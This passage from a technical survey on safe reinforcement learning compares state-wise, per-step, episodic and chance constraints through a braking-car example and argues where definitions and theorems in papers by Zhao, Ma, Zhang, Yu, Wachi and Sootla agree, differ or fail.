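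From 30 m, even full braking could only have delayed the collision to step 20. The failure is more serious when the car starts at 60 m, where it could still stop easily. It coasts to 40 m by step 10, its last chance to brake in time, but the check first corrects an action at step 29. By then the collision has been certain for about 1.8 s, even though every earlier cost was 0 and every earlier action had passed the check.

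Zhang and colleagues object to enforcing a cost limit separately at each step because some actions affect states many steps later, and one step may not be enough to get out of danger.

Looking a little further ahead may not help either. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* shows this on its own version of the braking task, with a controller that plans five steps ahead and replans after each step. The controller considers only the constraints within those five steps, so it reaches a state from which it can no longer stop in time. A long enough planning horizon avoids the problem. For the car described here, 40 steps would suffice, because braking from 20 m/s to a standstill takes 4 s. But planning over 40 steps requires a model of how the car moves, which a model-free agent does not have.

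The constraint itself still requires foresight, because cₜ ≤ ε must hold with probability 1 for every t, which makes it a condition on whole trajectories. A car that coasts all the way from 60 m violates it, because the cost at step 30 is 1, so every policy that satisfies it brakes in time. A test of the next action applies the same inequality at a single t and doesn't check whether later steps can be safe. Two methods can therefore state the same constraint but protect the car very differently, depending on whether they look for a policy that satisfies it at every step or only test each action as it comes.

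Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues say the greatest difficulty in their version of the problem is that the agent may have no safe action. If the limit is 0.1 and every available action has a cost of 0.5, the agent cannot comply. They make two assumptions to deal with this. The first is that the best policy always stays below the limit by some margin, which does not help an agent that has already strayed from that policy. The second is that an emergency stop can return the agent to its starting state from anywhere.

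Their algorithm, MASE, estimates the cost of each action and the uncertainty of that estimate, and allows only actions that are safe with high probability. If no action qualifies, it uses the emergency stop and penalizes the action that led there. The penalty is smaller when the estimates are uncertain, since the stop may then have been unnecessary. Ordinary value learning can propagate this penalty to earlier states, so the agent may learn to avoid the steps that lead toward danger as well as the last one. The emergency stop is more realistic for some machines than for others. An operator can often halt a slow robot and put it back, but nobody can do that with a car moving at 20 m/s, 2 m from an obstacle. Wachi and colleagues note that human intervention may be too expensive in hazardous environments.

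### When a one-step check is enough

An accurate one-step check is enough if every state within the limit has an action that keeps the next state within the limit. The agent then always has a permitted action, and the safe set is the same as the feasible set.

Checking each action as it is taken is usually enough when the action directly controls the limited quantity. If the action is a motor's torque and the limit applies to that torque, the agent only has to cap it. In Dalal and colleagues' ball tasks, the action sets the ball's velocity, so even a ball beside a wall can stop or turn back at once. Similarly, a robot that may release a glass only over a stable surface needs a check only at the moment of release, as long as it can keep holding the glass.

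The spaceship is harder because its action sets a force, and the ship keeps drifting after its engines reverse. A margin of 0.05 was enough for the speeds it reached in those experiments. For the braking car, the margin would have to be 40 m at 20 m/s but only 2.5 m at 5 m/s. A fixed margin of 40 m would prevent the collision but would also keep a car at walking pace 40 m from the obstacle. A margin that depends on speed avoids this, but the check then becomes x ≥ v²/10, which defines the feasible set. Designers who know how the system moves can build this condition into a one-step check, for instance as a barrier function, but a model-free agent would have to learn it.

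Direct control must also be fast enough. Braking acts directly on the car's speed, so a constant speed limit is easy to keep once the car is below it. But if the limit falls from 20 to 10 m/s and braking removes at most 0.5 m/s in each 0.1 s step, the car needs at least 2 s to slow down. In the formulation by Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, the agent learns each limit only when it takes effect, so a car travelling at 20 m/s at that moment has no permitted action. If the state included the coming limit, a policy could learn to slow down early, but a constraint that checks only the next step would still not require it to.

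## State-wise constraints on what follows from each state

A one-step check lets the car coast from 60 m to a point where a collision is certain, because no state along the way is a violation. To protect the car, a constraint has to limit what follows from each state, so that it distinguishes states where the car can still stop from states where it cannot. Authors use "state-wise" for at least four different limits, and not all of them limit what follows from a state.

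### Safe now and safe forever

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe safety with a constraint function h and distinguish three sets:

- The safe set contains every state with h(s) ≤ 0. Nothing is wrong in these states at this moment.
- The feasible set of a policy π contains every state from which π keeps h at or below 0 now and at all later steps.
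- The largest feasible set contains every state from which at least one policy can do this.

Each policy's feasible set lies inside the largest feasible set, which lies inside the safe set. When no policy is named, "the feasible set" means the largest one.

For the braking car, with h(s) = −x, the safe set is every state with x ≥ 0, whatever the speed. The largest feasible set is the region x ≥ v²/10. At 20 m/s, the car is in the safe set but outside the feasible set at 30 m, and in both sets at 60 m.

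A single policy's feasible set may be much smaller than the largest one. A car that always brakes at 2.5 m/s² needs 80 m to stop from 20 m/s, so the state at 60 m is outside this policy's feasible set even though harder braking would prevent the collision. An agent that mistook this set for the largest one would avoid many states it could handle and so lose reward. In the experiments of *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, a policy's feasible set grew during training. After 10 iterations, fast cars still crashed from states in which they could have stopped in time. After 10,000 iterations, the set was close to the largest one.

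Ma and colleagues mapped the feasible set of a policy trained under a constraint that averages over starting states. They drove the car from 10,000 starting states, spaced 0.1 m and 0.1 m/s apart, and recorded which runs ended in a collision. The resulting boundary matched the true one poorly. They attribute the mismatch to the averaging, but their constraint also covered only ten predicted steps, which may explain part of it.

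The tutorial on feasibility theory has two terms for describing how one-step checks fail. The real requirement is h ≤ 0 forever, but an algorithm usually enforces a substitute, such as h ≤ 0 at the next step. A state is "initially feasible" if some policy satisfies the substitute from there. It is "endlessly feasible" if the agent can also keep satisfying the substitute, whichever permitted actions it chooses. Under the one-step check, the car is initially feasible but not endlessly feasible at both 60 m and 30 m, so the check does not distinguish 60 m, where the car can still avoid a violation, from 30 m, where it cannot.

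The two kinds of feasibility coincide if the substitute also requires the next state to be in the largest feasible set. A model-free agent therefore needs to learn a quantity that identifies the states in this set.

### Four limits with the same name

Zhao and colleagues limit single transitions. In their state-wise constrained Markov decision process, a policy is admissible only if

c(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ≤ w

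on every transition of every trajectory that the policy can produce. They also describe such constraints as instantaneous and deterministic, and this one is the same as the instantaneous constraint that must hold with certainty. The limited quantity belongs to one step and includes no future cost. For the car, w can be 0, and no policy meets that limit from 30 m, because even full braking ends in a collision.

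Ma and colleagues limit the expected future cost from the start of a run:

E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … | s₀ = s ] ≤ d for every feasible starting state s

Their feasible states are those from which some policy can keep this expectation at or below d, so the feasible region depends on d. From 30 m, the lowest achievable value is 0.82, for the collision at step 20 under full braking. The state is infeasible if d = 0.1 but feasible if d = 0.9, although the collision is certain in both cases. In their own robot navigation tasks, Ma and colleagues set d = 10. They derive this from a tolerated rate of one unsafe action in ten steps, assuming that unsafe actions are spread evenly over the run. A state in those tasks is feasible if the robot can keep violations fairly rare from there, even if it cannot avoid them entirely.

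Zhang and colleagues apply a similar limit at every state the agent visits:

Q_c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ δ for every t ≥ 0

All the experiments use a limit of δ = 0.1. At 30 m with full braking, Q_c is again 0.82, more than eight times the limit, and it rises to 1 as the collision approaches. At 60 m, Q_c depends on what the policy does after the current action. If the car coasts for one step and then brakes in time, Q_c is 0. If it never brakes, the collision is 30 steps away and Q_c is 0.74.

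Yu and colleagues replace the sum of costs with the worst moment of the trajectory. The worst future violation is

V_h(s) = max( h(s₀), h(s₁), h(s₂), … ) with s₀ = s

and the constraint is V_h(s) ≤ 0, which holds exactly when s is in the policy's feasible set. With full braking from 60 m, the car stops 20 m short of the obstacle and V_h = −20. From 30 m it needs 40 m, so the best achievable value is 10: the car would come to rest 10 m beyond the near face of the obstacle.

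This overlap appears only if the simulation lets the car pass through the obstacle. At contact, x = 0, so h = 0, which still counts as safe. If the run ended there, V_h would be 0 and the policy would appear to satisfy the constraint. A designer can avoid this by requiring a gap, for example with h(s) = 0.5 − x.

| Source | What is limited | At which states | Expected or worst case | Assumptions |
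|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Cost of each transition, at most w | Every state on every possible trajectory | Worst case over steps and over chance | Some policy can comply from every starting state |
| Ma and colleagues | Expected future cost, at most d | Starting states from which some policy can comply | Expected over chance, discounted over time | Chance allowed; d also determines which states are feasible |
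| Zhang and colleagues | Expected future cost of the chosen action, at most δ | Every visited state | Expected over chance, discounted over time | Chance allowed; some action complies at every visited state |
| Yu and colleagues | Worst future violation, at most 0 | Starting states in the largest feasible set | Worst case over steps | Environment and policy both deterministic |

If the cost is 1 when h > 0 and 0 otherwise, nothing is random, and w, d and δ are all zero, then the same trajectories from any given feasible start satisfy all four conditions. This may be why authors switch between them so readily. For example, the survey by Zhao and colleagues lists Zhang and colleagues' method among those that pursue a hard limit on every transition, although that method uses a positive limit on expected future cost. With positive thresholds or random outcomes, a policy can satisfy some of the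 conditions and violate others.

### Starting states, visited states and chance

Suppose every run begins 480 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s and the policy never brakes, so the car hits the obstacle at step 240. The expected future cost at the start is 0.99²⁴⁰ ≈ 0.09, so the policy satisfies Ma and colleagues' limit with d = 0.1. The policy breaks Zhang and colleagues' limit with δ = 0.1, because discounting restarts at every visited state. By step 11, the collision is only 229 steps away, so Q_c is just above 0.1.

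The difference disappears if the starting states are varied enough. If some runs began at 450 m and 20 m/s, Ma and colleagues' limit would apply there too, and the policy would fail it, because from that distance the collision comes at step 225 and the expected future cost is 0.104. A limit on starting states becomes stricter as the range of possible starts widens, while a limit on visited states already applies to every state the car reaches.

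Constraining the worst future violation leaves no such gap along a trajectory. The maximum of h over a whole run is at least as large as its maximum over any later part, so a run that starts with V_h ≤ 0 keeps V_h ≤ 0 at every state it passes through. But the constraint does not cover states that no run visits. If every run starts at 100 m and the policy brakes early, it may never reach the state at 45 m and 20 m/s, and the constraint does not determine what it would do there. The choice of starting states is therefore part of the safety requirement. Yu and colleagues prove that when the possible starting states include all of the largest feasible set, any policy that satisfies their constraint is safe from every state in that set.

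The definitions also differ when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose the road is slippery in 5% of runs, which limits braking to 4 m/s², and the car detects this only when it first brakes. Each run starts at 60 m and 20 m/s. The policy coasts for six steps to 48 m and then brakes as hard as it can. On a dry road it stops with 8 m to spare. On a slippery road it needs 50 m, so it hits the obstacle 40 steps later at 4 m/s. If it had braked from the start, it would have stopped in time on either road.

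At the start of the run, the expected future cost of this policy is 0.05 × 0.99⁴⁶ ≈ 0.03, well below a limit of 0.1. After one step of braking on a slippery road, however, the car is certain to collide in 39 steps, and Q_c is 0.68. The policy satisfies Ma and colleagues' constraint as long as no run can start in that later state. It violates Zhang and colleagues' constraint in one run in twenty, even though that constraint is also written as an expectation. It violates Zhao and colleagues' constraint because a collision is possible on some trajectory.

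A limit on Q_c at every visited state therefore allows little risk when earlier states show that a violation is becoming likely, and more when there is no such warning. If an action carries a 5% chance of an immediate collision and no other danger, its Q_c is about 0.05, and no state before the collision shows which runs will end in one.

Yu and colleagues assume that each action has exactly one outcome, which excludes examples like the slippery road. They consider this reasonable for safe control problems. In a random environment, the maximum of h along a trajectory is random, so a designer would have to decide whether to limit its average, its highest possible value or the probability that it exceeds 0. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* also assumes a deterministic environment, but it allows a policy that chooses actions at random, and counts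 a state as feasible only if the agent stays in the safe set with probability 1.

### States from which no policy can comply

An episodic constraint can be met even if collision is unavoidable from some starting states, because it averages the cost over all of them. Suppose the car starts each run at 20 m/s, at a distance from the obstacle drawn uniformly between 30 and 80 m. In a fifth of the runs, it starts closer than 40 m and can't avoid the obstacle. These runs contribute about 0.15 to the expected discounted cost however well the car brakes. The car can therefore meet a budget of 0.2, and the remaining 0.05 allows some collisions that it could have avoided.

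A limit at every state is not averaged over runs, so safer runs cannot offset these. Zhao and colleagues make no exception for them, so no policy is admissible in this example under their definition. A policy that brakes whenever braking can help and one that never brakes both fail, and the definition does not rank one above the other. The constraint is useful only if the designer ensures that every run starts inside the feasible set.

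*Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explicitly assumes that from every safe state, some sequence of actions keeps the agent in safe states. MASE assumes an emergency stop, which serves a similar purpose. Neither assumption fits a car that may meet an obstacle 30 m ahead.

Ma and colleagues instead remove infeasible starting states from the constraint. They argue that trying to make these states safe would harm the algorithm's performance elsewhere. But the objective still includes the reward from every starting state. Taken literally, this means the car at 30 m has no constraint and a reward that favours gentle braking, so the best policy would coast into the obstacle at 20 m/s even though it could have slowed to 10 m/s.

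This is not what they want, since they describe their method as finding the safest possible policy in infeasible states. The algorithm does this by increasing its penalty weight wherever the limit remains violated, until cost outweighs reward. Another method that solved the stated problem would not be guaranteed to find the safest policy in those states.

Yu and colleagues put the desired behaviour into the objective. Their problem is to maximise the average over starting states of

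- the expected discounted reward V(s), if s is in the largest feasible set
- −V_h(s), if it is not

subject to V_h(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state in the largest feasible set. The car at 30 m must now make its worst violation as small as possible. Braking at 4 m/s² would give an overlap of 20 m and full braking gives 10 m, so it brakes fully. Under full braking, the overlap equals the distance the car would still have needed at the moment of impact, so a smaller overlap also means a slower collision. *FAITH* (2026) adopts the same division, and maximises reward subject to safety only for runs that start inside the feasible set.

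Zhang and colleagues state their limit for every visited state but define the optimal action only "in any feasible state". In training, they subtract a penalty proportional to the amount by which Q_c exceeds δ. This penalty still discourages future cost when no action can meet the limit, but its weight is finite, so a large enough reward could outweigh it.

Minimising expected future cost and minimising the worst violation can also lead to different behaviour in a hopeless state. Suppose an agent must choose between a light knock now and a heavy crash 50 steps later, and each costs 1. The discounted cost is 1 for the knock and about 0.61 for the crash, so a policy that minimises expected future cost chooses the crash. If h measures the severity of the impact, a policy that minimises V_h chooses the knock. But V_h depends only on the worst violation. Once a violation of 10 is unavoidable,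 avoiding a second violation of 5 does not reduce V_h, although it would reduce a sum of costs.

### How recent papers use the terms

Papers from 2025 and 2026 use "state-wise" in different senses, although the sets defined by Yu and colleagues are now widely used. Two papers on learning from recorded data, *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) and *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026), use the largest feasible set and identify it through the lowest achievable V_h. Control theorists call this approach Hamilton–Jacobi reachability.

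*Safe Score Matching* (2026) defines a "hard state-wise constraint" as the requirement that h be at most 0 at every step. It sets each step's cost to max(h, 0), so this is Zhao and colleagues' limit with w = 0. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is closer to Ma and colleagues' formulation, because it limits future cost from every possible starting state. But its threshold is zero and costs are never negative, so a starting state satisfies the limit only if no violation ever follows.

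*MDPO* (2026) trains robot hands to manipulate objects under a state-wise constraint that limits the highest cost in a run. The algorithm stores the highest cost so far and, when a new cost exceeds it, records the difference as an increment. Costs of 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.7 give increments of 0.2, 0.3, 0 and 0.2, which add up to the maximum of 0.7. Methods designed for cumulative costs can then handle the constraint. The feasibility tutorial describes an earlier method that limits the expected value of this maximum, which allows low-cost runs to offset high-cost ones. With a limit of 0.7, half the runs may reach 1.4 if the other half stay at 0.

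The use of "safe" and "feasible" also varies between papers. The tutorial calls the safe set the "constrained set" and the largest feasible set the "maximum endlessly feasible region". *Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees* (2026) uses "constraint set" for the states that are safe now, and reverses the signs so that positive values mean safety. In *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the safe states are a subset of the feasible ones, whereas Yu and colleagues make the feasible states a subset of the safe ones. That paper assumes that an agent can always remain among its safe states, so the car at 30 m cannot count as safe there, but for Yu and colleagues it is safe and not feasible.

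The term "feasible policy" needs the most care because papers define it differently. Yu and colleagues call a policy feasible if its feasible set contains at least one state, and *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* uses the same definition. By this definition, a policy that never brakes is feasible, because a car that is already standing still never hits anything. Ma and colleagues call a policy feasible only if it meets the limit from every feasible starting state. With d = 0.1, the policy that never brakes is infeasible by their definition if any run can start at 60 m and 20 m/s.

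## Which constraint implies which, and when a limit at every step is stricter

One constraint is stricter than another if every policy that satisfies the first also satisfies the second, but not the other way round. Papers on safe reinforcement learning often say that a limit at every step or state is stricter than a budget for the whole run. Whether this is true depends on the numerical values of the two limits as well as their form. The arguments below assume that costs are never negative, and the examples use γ = 0.99 unless stated otherwise.

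### From each step to the total

Suppose a policy keeps the expected cost of every step at or below ε. Its expected discounted total is then at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ)

so a per-step limit of ε = (1 − γ)d guarantees a budget of d. This argument needs only the loosest per-step limit, which averages over all the states the agent might have reached. The tighter versions imply that one, so they guarantee the budget too. For an undiscounted run of H steps, the matching limit is d/H.

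Staying within the budget does not imply meeting the per-step limit, as Zhang and colleagues note. If the budget d is 1, the matching per-step limit is 0.01. A policy that incurs a cost of 1 at the first step and nothing afterward stays within the budget, but its first-step cost is 100 times the per-step limit.

A budget does put some limit on each step. No single term of the discounted sum can exceed the whole sum, so γᵗE[ cₜ ] ≤ d, and therefore

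E[ cₜ ] ≤ d/γᵗ

This limit grows from d at the first step to 152d at step 500. With a budget of d = 0.01, the limit at step 500 is 1.52, which a cost of 0 or 1 can never exceed, so a car that always crashes at that step can still satisfy the budget.

A per-step limit is stricter than a budget only if the limit is small enough. A limit of 0.1 on each step allows a discounted total of 10, which exceeds a budget of 1. A policy can also stay within that budget while exceeding 0.1 on some steps, so in this case neither constraint implies the other.

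### From every start to the average

The episodic constraint averages expected future cost over the possible starting states. If that cost is at most d from every starting state, the average is also at most d (Ma and colleagues, Theorem 8).

The theorem needs the assumption that every possible start is feasible because the state-wise constraint exempts infeasible starts. In the earlier example with starts between 30 and 80 m from the obstacle, a car that brakes fully collides only from starts that are infeasible at d = 0.1. It therefore satisfies the state-wise constraint, although the collisions bring its average cost to about 0.15, which is above d.

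The converse of the theorem is false even when every start is feasible. Suppose the expected future cost is 0 from 90% of starts and 1 from the other 10%. The average is 0.1, so the policy meets a budget of 0.1, but the expected cost from those 10% of starts is ten times the budget. In general, under an average budget of d, a share p of the starts can each have an expected cost of up to d/p if the other starts have zero cost.

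Ma and colleagues observed something similar in Point-Button, a Safety Gym task in which a robot collects bonuses among moving and fixed obstacles. They trained a policy with TRPO-Lagrangian, which limits only the average cost, and plotted the expected future cost of a batch of states. The distribution was roughly symmetric and peaked near the limit of 10, so about half the states were above the limit despite an acceptable average. The batch came from training data and was not confined to starting states, so the plot does not directly measure how expected cost varied between starting states.

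### From visited states to starts

The first state of a run is also a visited state. If Q_c ≤ δ at every state the agent visits, for whatever action it takes there, the expected future cost from every start is therefore at most δ. To guarantee the limit on Q_c in turn, it is enough that every action the policy might take, in every state it might reach, has an expected cost of at most (1 − γ)δ. The geometric sum above then applies from any visited state onward. Together, these steps form a chain:

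1. Every action has an expected cost of at most (1 − γ)δ.
2. It follows that Q_c ≤ δ at every visited state.
3. It follows that the expected future cost is at most δ from every start.
4. It follows that J_c ≤ δ.

None of these implications holds in reverse. For example, an action with a 5% chance of an immediate collision and no other risk is within a limit of δ = 0.1, but its expected cost is 0.05, and the first condition allows only 0.001.

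The collision at step 500 shows why the third condition does not imply the second. The expected future cost at the start is 0.0066, but discounting restarts at every visited state, so Q_c rises as the collision approaches. It has passed 0.01 by step 42 and 0.1 by step 271, when the car is still 448 m from the obstacle and has more than 20 seconds before its last chance to brake. At the collision, Q_c = 1. The policy therefore fails a state-wise limit of 0.1 or 0.01 at visited states, although it meets a budget of either size.

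These implications still hold only if the limits match. In Ma and colleagues' navigation tasks, the limit on expected future cost is 10. A policy that is unsafe with probability 0.1 at every step meets this limit at every state, but its expected cost is ten times an episodic budget of 1.

### How far ahead the limit applies

The recursion for Q_c adds the expected cost of the current step to a discounted future term that is never negative. So if Q_c ≤ δ at every visited state, the expected cost of each step is at most δ, however long the run is.

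Proposition 1 of Zhang and colleagues gives a weaker guarantee. If

δ ≤ εγᵀ

then a policy that keeps Q_c ≤ δ at every visited state has an expected cost of at most ε at each step within a planning span of T. Their proof is by contradiction. If the expected cost exceeded ε at some step T′ < T, then seen from the start of the span it would contribute more than εγᵀ′ to the expected future cost. That is more than δ, so the policy would already have broken the limit.

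The proof uses the limit at only one state, but the policy must meet it at every state, including the one where the cost arises, before any discounting. With δ = 0.1 and T = 100, the proposition limits the expected cost of each step to 0.27 for the next 100 steps, whereas applying the limit at the state where the cost arises gives 0.1 for every step of the run.

The factor γᵀ is still useful, because it shows how early a check at one state can reveal a coming violation. A violation k steps ahead with probability p adds pγᵏ to Q_c. With δ = 0.1 and costs of 0 or 1, it breaks the limit by itself if p is above the following values:

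| Steps until the violation | Probability needed to break the limit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 20 | 12% |
| 100 | 27% |
| 200 | 75% |
| 229 | 99.9% |
| 230 or more | Impossible |

A check can therefore detect an inevitable violation up to 229 steps ahead, but a violation with a probability of 20% only about 68 steps ahead. Zhang and colleagues describe δ = 0.1 as equivalent to a safe planning span of at least 100 steps, which is correct for the inevitable violation but not for the one with a probability of 20%.

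The paper uses the proposition to argue that a smaller δ need not make the agent too cautious. If a racing car can avoid an obstacle by slowing down within the last 20 steps, looking further ahead does not change what it should do before then. The argument is sound when nothing is random, because a policy that will brake in time has Q_c = 0 at every state, even while the car is coasting, and so satisfies any δ.

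When nothing is random, the value of δ does not affect which policies are admissible, as long as it is below 1 and costs are 0 or 1. Any violation makes Q_c at least 1 when it happens, so limits of 0.1 and 0.9 both rule out every violation. Both limits also admit the same policies as Yu and colleagues' requirement that the worst future violation be at most 0, provided that every start is feasible and a cost of 1 means h > 0. The limits differ in how early Q_c exceeds them, which can matter to an algorithm that is still learning.

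When outcomes are random, lowering δ can exclude useful policies. Suppose every available action carries an unavoidable risk of 0.0001. The expected future cost is then at least 0.0001/(1 − 0.99) = 0.01. A limit of 0.1 allows ten times that minimum, but no policy can meet a limit of 0.001.

### Zero limits and small positive ones

When the limit is zero, the constraints are equivalent. If the expected discounted total is 0, every cost must be 0 with probability 1, because non-negative costs cannot cancel out. The expected future cost is then 0 at every state the agent visits, apart from states it reaches with probability 0. Conversely, a limit of zero at every step or visited state makes the total zero.

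All three kinds of constraint, including the hard limit on every transition, therefore admit the same policies from the same starts. If some starts are infeasible, Ma and colleagues' version is no longer equivalent to the others, because only it exempts those starts. Even when the constraints are equivalent, a cost estimated at each state can guide a learning agent better than a total for the whole run.

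With a positive limit, a policy can satisfy every condition in the chain and still violate safety often. Suppose each step carries an independent risk of 0.001 and the run continues after a violation. The expected future cost is 0.001/(1 − 0.99) = 0.1 at every state, exactly the limit that Zhang and colleagues use. Over 1,000 steps, the probability of at least one violation is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

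If each step lasts 0.1 seconds, this averages one violation every 100 seconds. If a violation ends the run, the limit allows slightly more risk, about 0.0011 per step, because no later violation can add to the cost. The probability of a violation within 1,000 steps is then about 67%.

This happens because discounting restarts at every state, which also exposes the late collision. Each state's limit covers mainly the next few hundred steps, and the next state has a new limit of the same size, so the agent can incur the permitted risk repeatedly. An undiscounted budget of 0.1 expected unsafe steps per 1,000-step run excludes this policy, which has an expected total of 1. But that budget also admits a policy that always has one violation from a tenth of the starts and none from the rest, which a limit of 0.1 at every visited state can exclude. At these numbers, neither constraint is stricter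 than the other.

### The probability of any violation in a run

A joint chance constraint directly limits the probability that something goes wrong during a run:

P( at least one step is unsafe ) ≤ ξ

It is "joint" because one probability covers all the steps. With ξ = 0.01, the policy in the last example fails by a wide margin.

In their survey, Wachi and colleagues describe this constraint as hard to solve directly, because it is not a sum of costs for separate steps. Researchers therefore often limit the expected number of unsafe steps instead. If N is the number of unsafe steps in a run, N is at least 1 whenever there is a violation and 0 otherwise, so

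P( N ≥ 1 ) ≤ E[ N ] = P( step 0 is unsafe ) + P( step 1 is unsafe ) + …

This is the union bound, also called Boole's inequality. It means that an undiscounted budget of ξ for the number of unsafe steps guarantees the chance constraint. For a run of 1,000 steps and ξ = 0.01, keeping the probability of a violation at each step at or below 0.00001 is enough.

The bound is exact if the first violation ends the run, because the number of unsafe steps N is then either 0 or 1. If the run continues, the bound can be very loose. Suppose a robot enters a forbidden area in 1% of runs and stays there for 50 steps. The probability of a violation is 0.01, but the expected number of unsafe steps is 0.5. This policy satisfies the chance constraint but exceeds a budget of 0.01 expected unsafe steps.

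A designer can close this gap by adding a flag to the state that records whether a violation has already occurred, and assigning a cost of 1 to the first violation only. The expected undiscounted total cost then equals the probability of a violation, and the policy can take the flag into account.

The bound does not hold for discounted costs, as the certain collision at step 500 shows, so the survey states the result for γ = 1. The earlier paper by Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues allows a discounted cost in its statement of the result, but its proof uses the undiscounted sum. A discounted budget could still guarantee the chance constraint in a run of 1,000 steps, but for ξ = 0.01 the budget would have to be about 0.0000004.

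A limit at every visited state gives a much better guarantee. Let qₜ be the average of Q_c over the states and actions at step t. The recursion for Q_c gives E[ cₜ ] = qₜ − γqₜ₊₁. Adding this up over H steps, most of each qₜ cancels, and since every qₜ is at most δ,

E[ c₀ + c₁ + … + c_{H−1} ] ≤ δ + (H − 1)(1 − γ)δ

For 1,000 steps, the right-hand side is 10.99δ, so a limit of δ = 0.1 allows at most 1.1 unsafe steps per run on average. The policy with a constant risk of 0.001 comes close to this maximum. A discounted budget of 0.1 allows far more unsafe steps, because a policy could be safe for the first 688 steps and unsafe at all of the remaining 312.

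By the union bound, the same inequality turns a state-wise limit into a chance constraint. A δ of at most about 0.0009 is enough to keep the probability of any violation in 1,000 steps below 1%, though a larger δ may sometimes be enough too. The experiments used δ = 0.1, which is more than a hundred times larger.

### A total budget as a series of limits

If a total budget must hold with certainty, the earlier conversion into per-step limits works because, as Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) point out in *Sauté RL*, a running total of non-negative costs can never fall. So the final total is within the budget exactly when the running total is within it at every step. Replacing the single constraint with one for each step lets the agent check during the run whether it is still within the budget.

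Before step t, the unspent part of the budget is

d − ( c₀ + γc₁ + … + γᵗ⁻¹cₜ₋₁ )

Dividing this by γᵗ gives the remaining budget bₜ introduced earlier. The condition cₜ ≤ bₜ is the same as γᵗcₜ being no larger than the unspent part, so it holds at every step exactly when the total never exceeds d. This is Lemma 1 in the survey by Wachi and colleagues. (The sum in its statement stops one step too early, but the proof includes the last cost.)

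These limits are no stricter than the budget they come from. With d = 1 and γ = 0.99, they allow the first step to incur a cost of 1, whereas the fixed limit (1 − γ)d allows only 0.01. A constraint can therefore apply at every step and still let the agent use the whole budget in one step.

A policy can follow the limits only if its input includes the remaining budget. Suppose a delivery robot can save time by crossing a wet floor at a cost of 1, and its undiscounted budget is 1. It may cross if it has incurred no cost so far, but must go round if it has already crossed another wet floor. The robot's position is the same in both cases, so a policy that depends only on position cannot make the right choice in both.

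Sootla and colleagues therefore add the remaining budget to the state. The agent updates it from each cost it receives, which requires no model of the environment. While the remaining budget is at least 0, the objective is unchanged. Once it becomes negative, the agent receives a large penalty n at each step in place of the ordinary reward. A negative budget can never return to 0 or above, so the penalty continues until the end of the run. Because only the environment changes, any standard algorithm can then learn the task. Since d is only the initial value of one state variable, training with different initial values produces a single policy for a range of budgets.

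In the ideal version, the penalty is infinite. Sootla and colleagues prove that, for any finite penalty n, an optimal policy needs only the ordinary state and the remaining budget. The proof assumes, among other things, bounded task costs and a continuous transition function. They also prove that the optimal values approach those of the ideal problem as n grows. This convergence does not guarantee that a policy trained with a particular n will never overspend.

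Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues compared Sauté RL with their own algorithm, MASE, on two Safety Gym tasks. Sauté RL was much safer than CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian but still exceeded the budget in some episodes. MASE used the remaining budget as its limit at each step, together with emergency stops. It met the constraint in every episode but earned less reward than the other methods after training had converged.

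The same technique can express a budget as the worst-case constraint of Yu and colleagues. They suggest setting h(s) to the negative of the remaining budget, so V_h is the largest amount by which the agent exceeds the budget along the trajectory, and V_h ≤ 0 means the agent never exceeds it.

### Where the conversion fails for averages

Lemma 2 in the survey extends the conversion to budgets that hold only on average. It replaces J_c(π) ≤ d with

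E[ cₜ ] ≤ E[ bₜ ] for every t

For any one policy, the two conditions are equivalent. But the average on the right depends on the cost that policy has accumulated so far, so the limit changes with the policy. The survey defines a per-step constraint with fixed limits that are part of the problem.

Fixed per-step limits cannot reproduce an episodic budget of 1 in a two-step task where the agent chooses at each step whether to incur a cost of 1.

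| Policy | Cost at step 0 | Cost at step 1 | Discounted total | Remaining budget before step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1.99 | 0 |

Policies A and B are within the budget, so the per-step limits must admit both. The limit must therefore be at least 1 at step 0 for A and at least 1 at step 1 for B. These limits also admit C, which uses almost twice the budget. The lemma avoids this only by giving A and B different limits at step 1.

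The survey uses this lemma to conclude that expected per-step constraints are at least as general as expected budgets. That conclusion is false if the limits are fixed and true only if they can depend on the policy. Policy-dependent limits are of little practical help, because an algorithm would have to estimate the policy's average cost up to step t to know the limit at that step, and the conversion was supposed to avoid such estimates.

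The version that holds with certainty also has limits that vary, but they depend only on costs the agent has already observed in the current run, so the agent can calculate them as it goes. The formulation of Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues allows such limits. However, they make the same mistake as Lemma 2 when they use averages that depend on the policy to convert an expected budget for visits to unsafe states into per-step limits that hold with probability 1. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that expected cumulative costs are outside the scope of their formulation.

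### Why a stricter constraint cannot raise the best reward

Ma and colleagues claim in Theorem 9 that the best policy under their state-wise constraint earns at least as much reward as the best policy under the average constraint. They reason that using a separate multiplier for each starting state is more flexible than using a single multiplier for all.

This conflicts with their Theorem 8. If every starting state is feasible, every policy that meets the state-wise limit also meets the average limit. Since both problems maximise the same reward, the best reward under the state-wise limit can equal the best under the average limit but cannot exceed it.

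A small example shows how much reward can be lost under the stricter constraint. Suppose two starts are equally likely and the limit on expected cost is 0.1. Each unit of expected cost brings 10 units of reward from the first start and 1 from the second. The state-wise constraint allows an expected cost of 0.1 from each start, for an average reward of (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55. The average constraint allows an expected cost of 0.2 from the first start and 0 from the second, for an average reward of 2/2 = 1.

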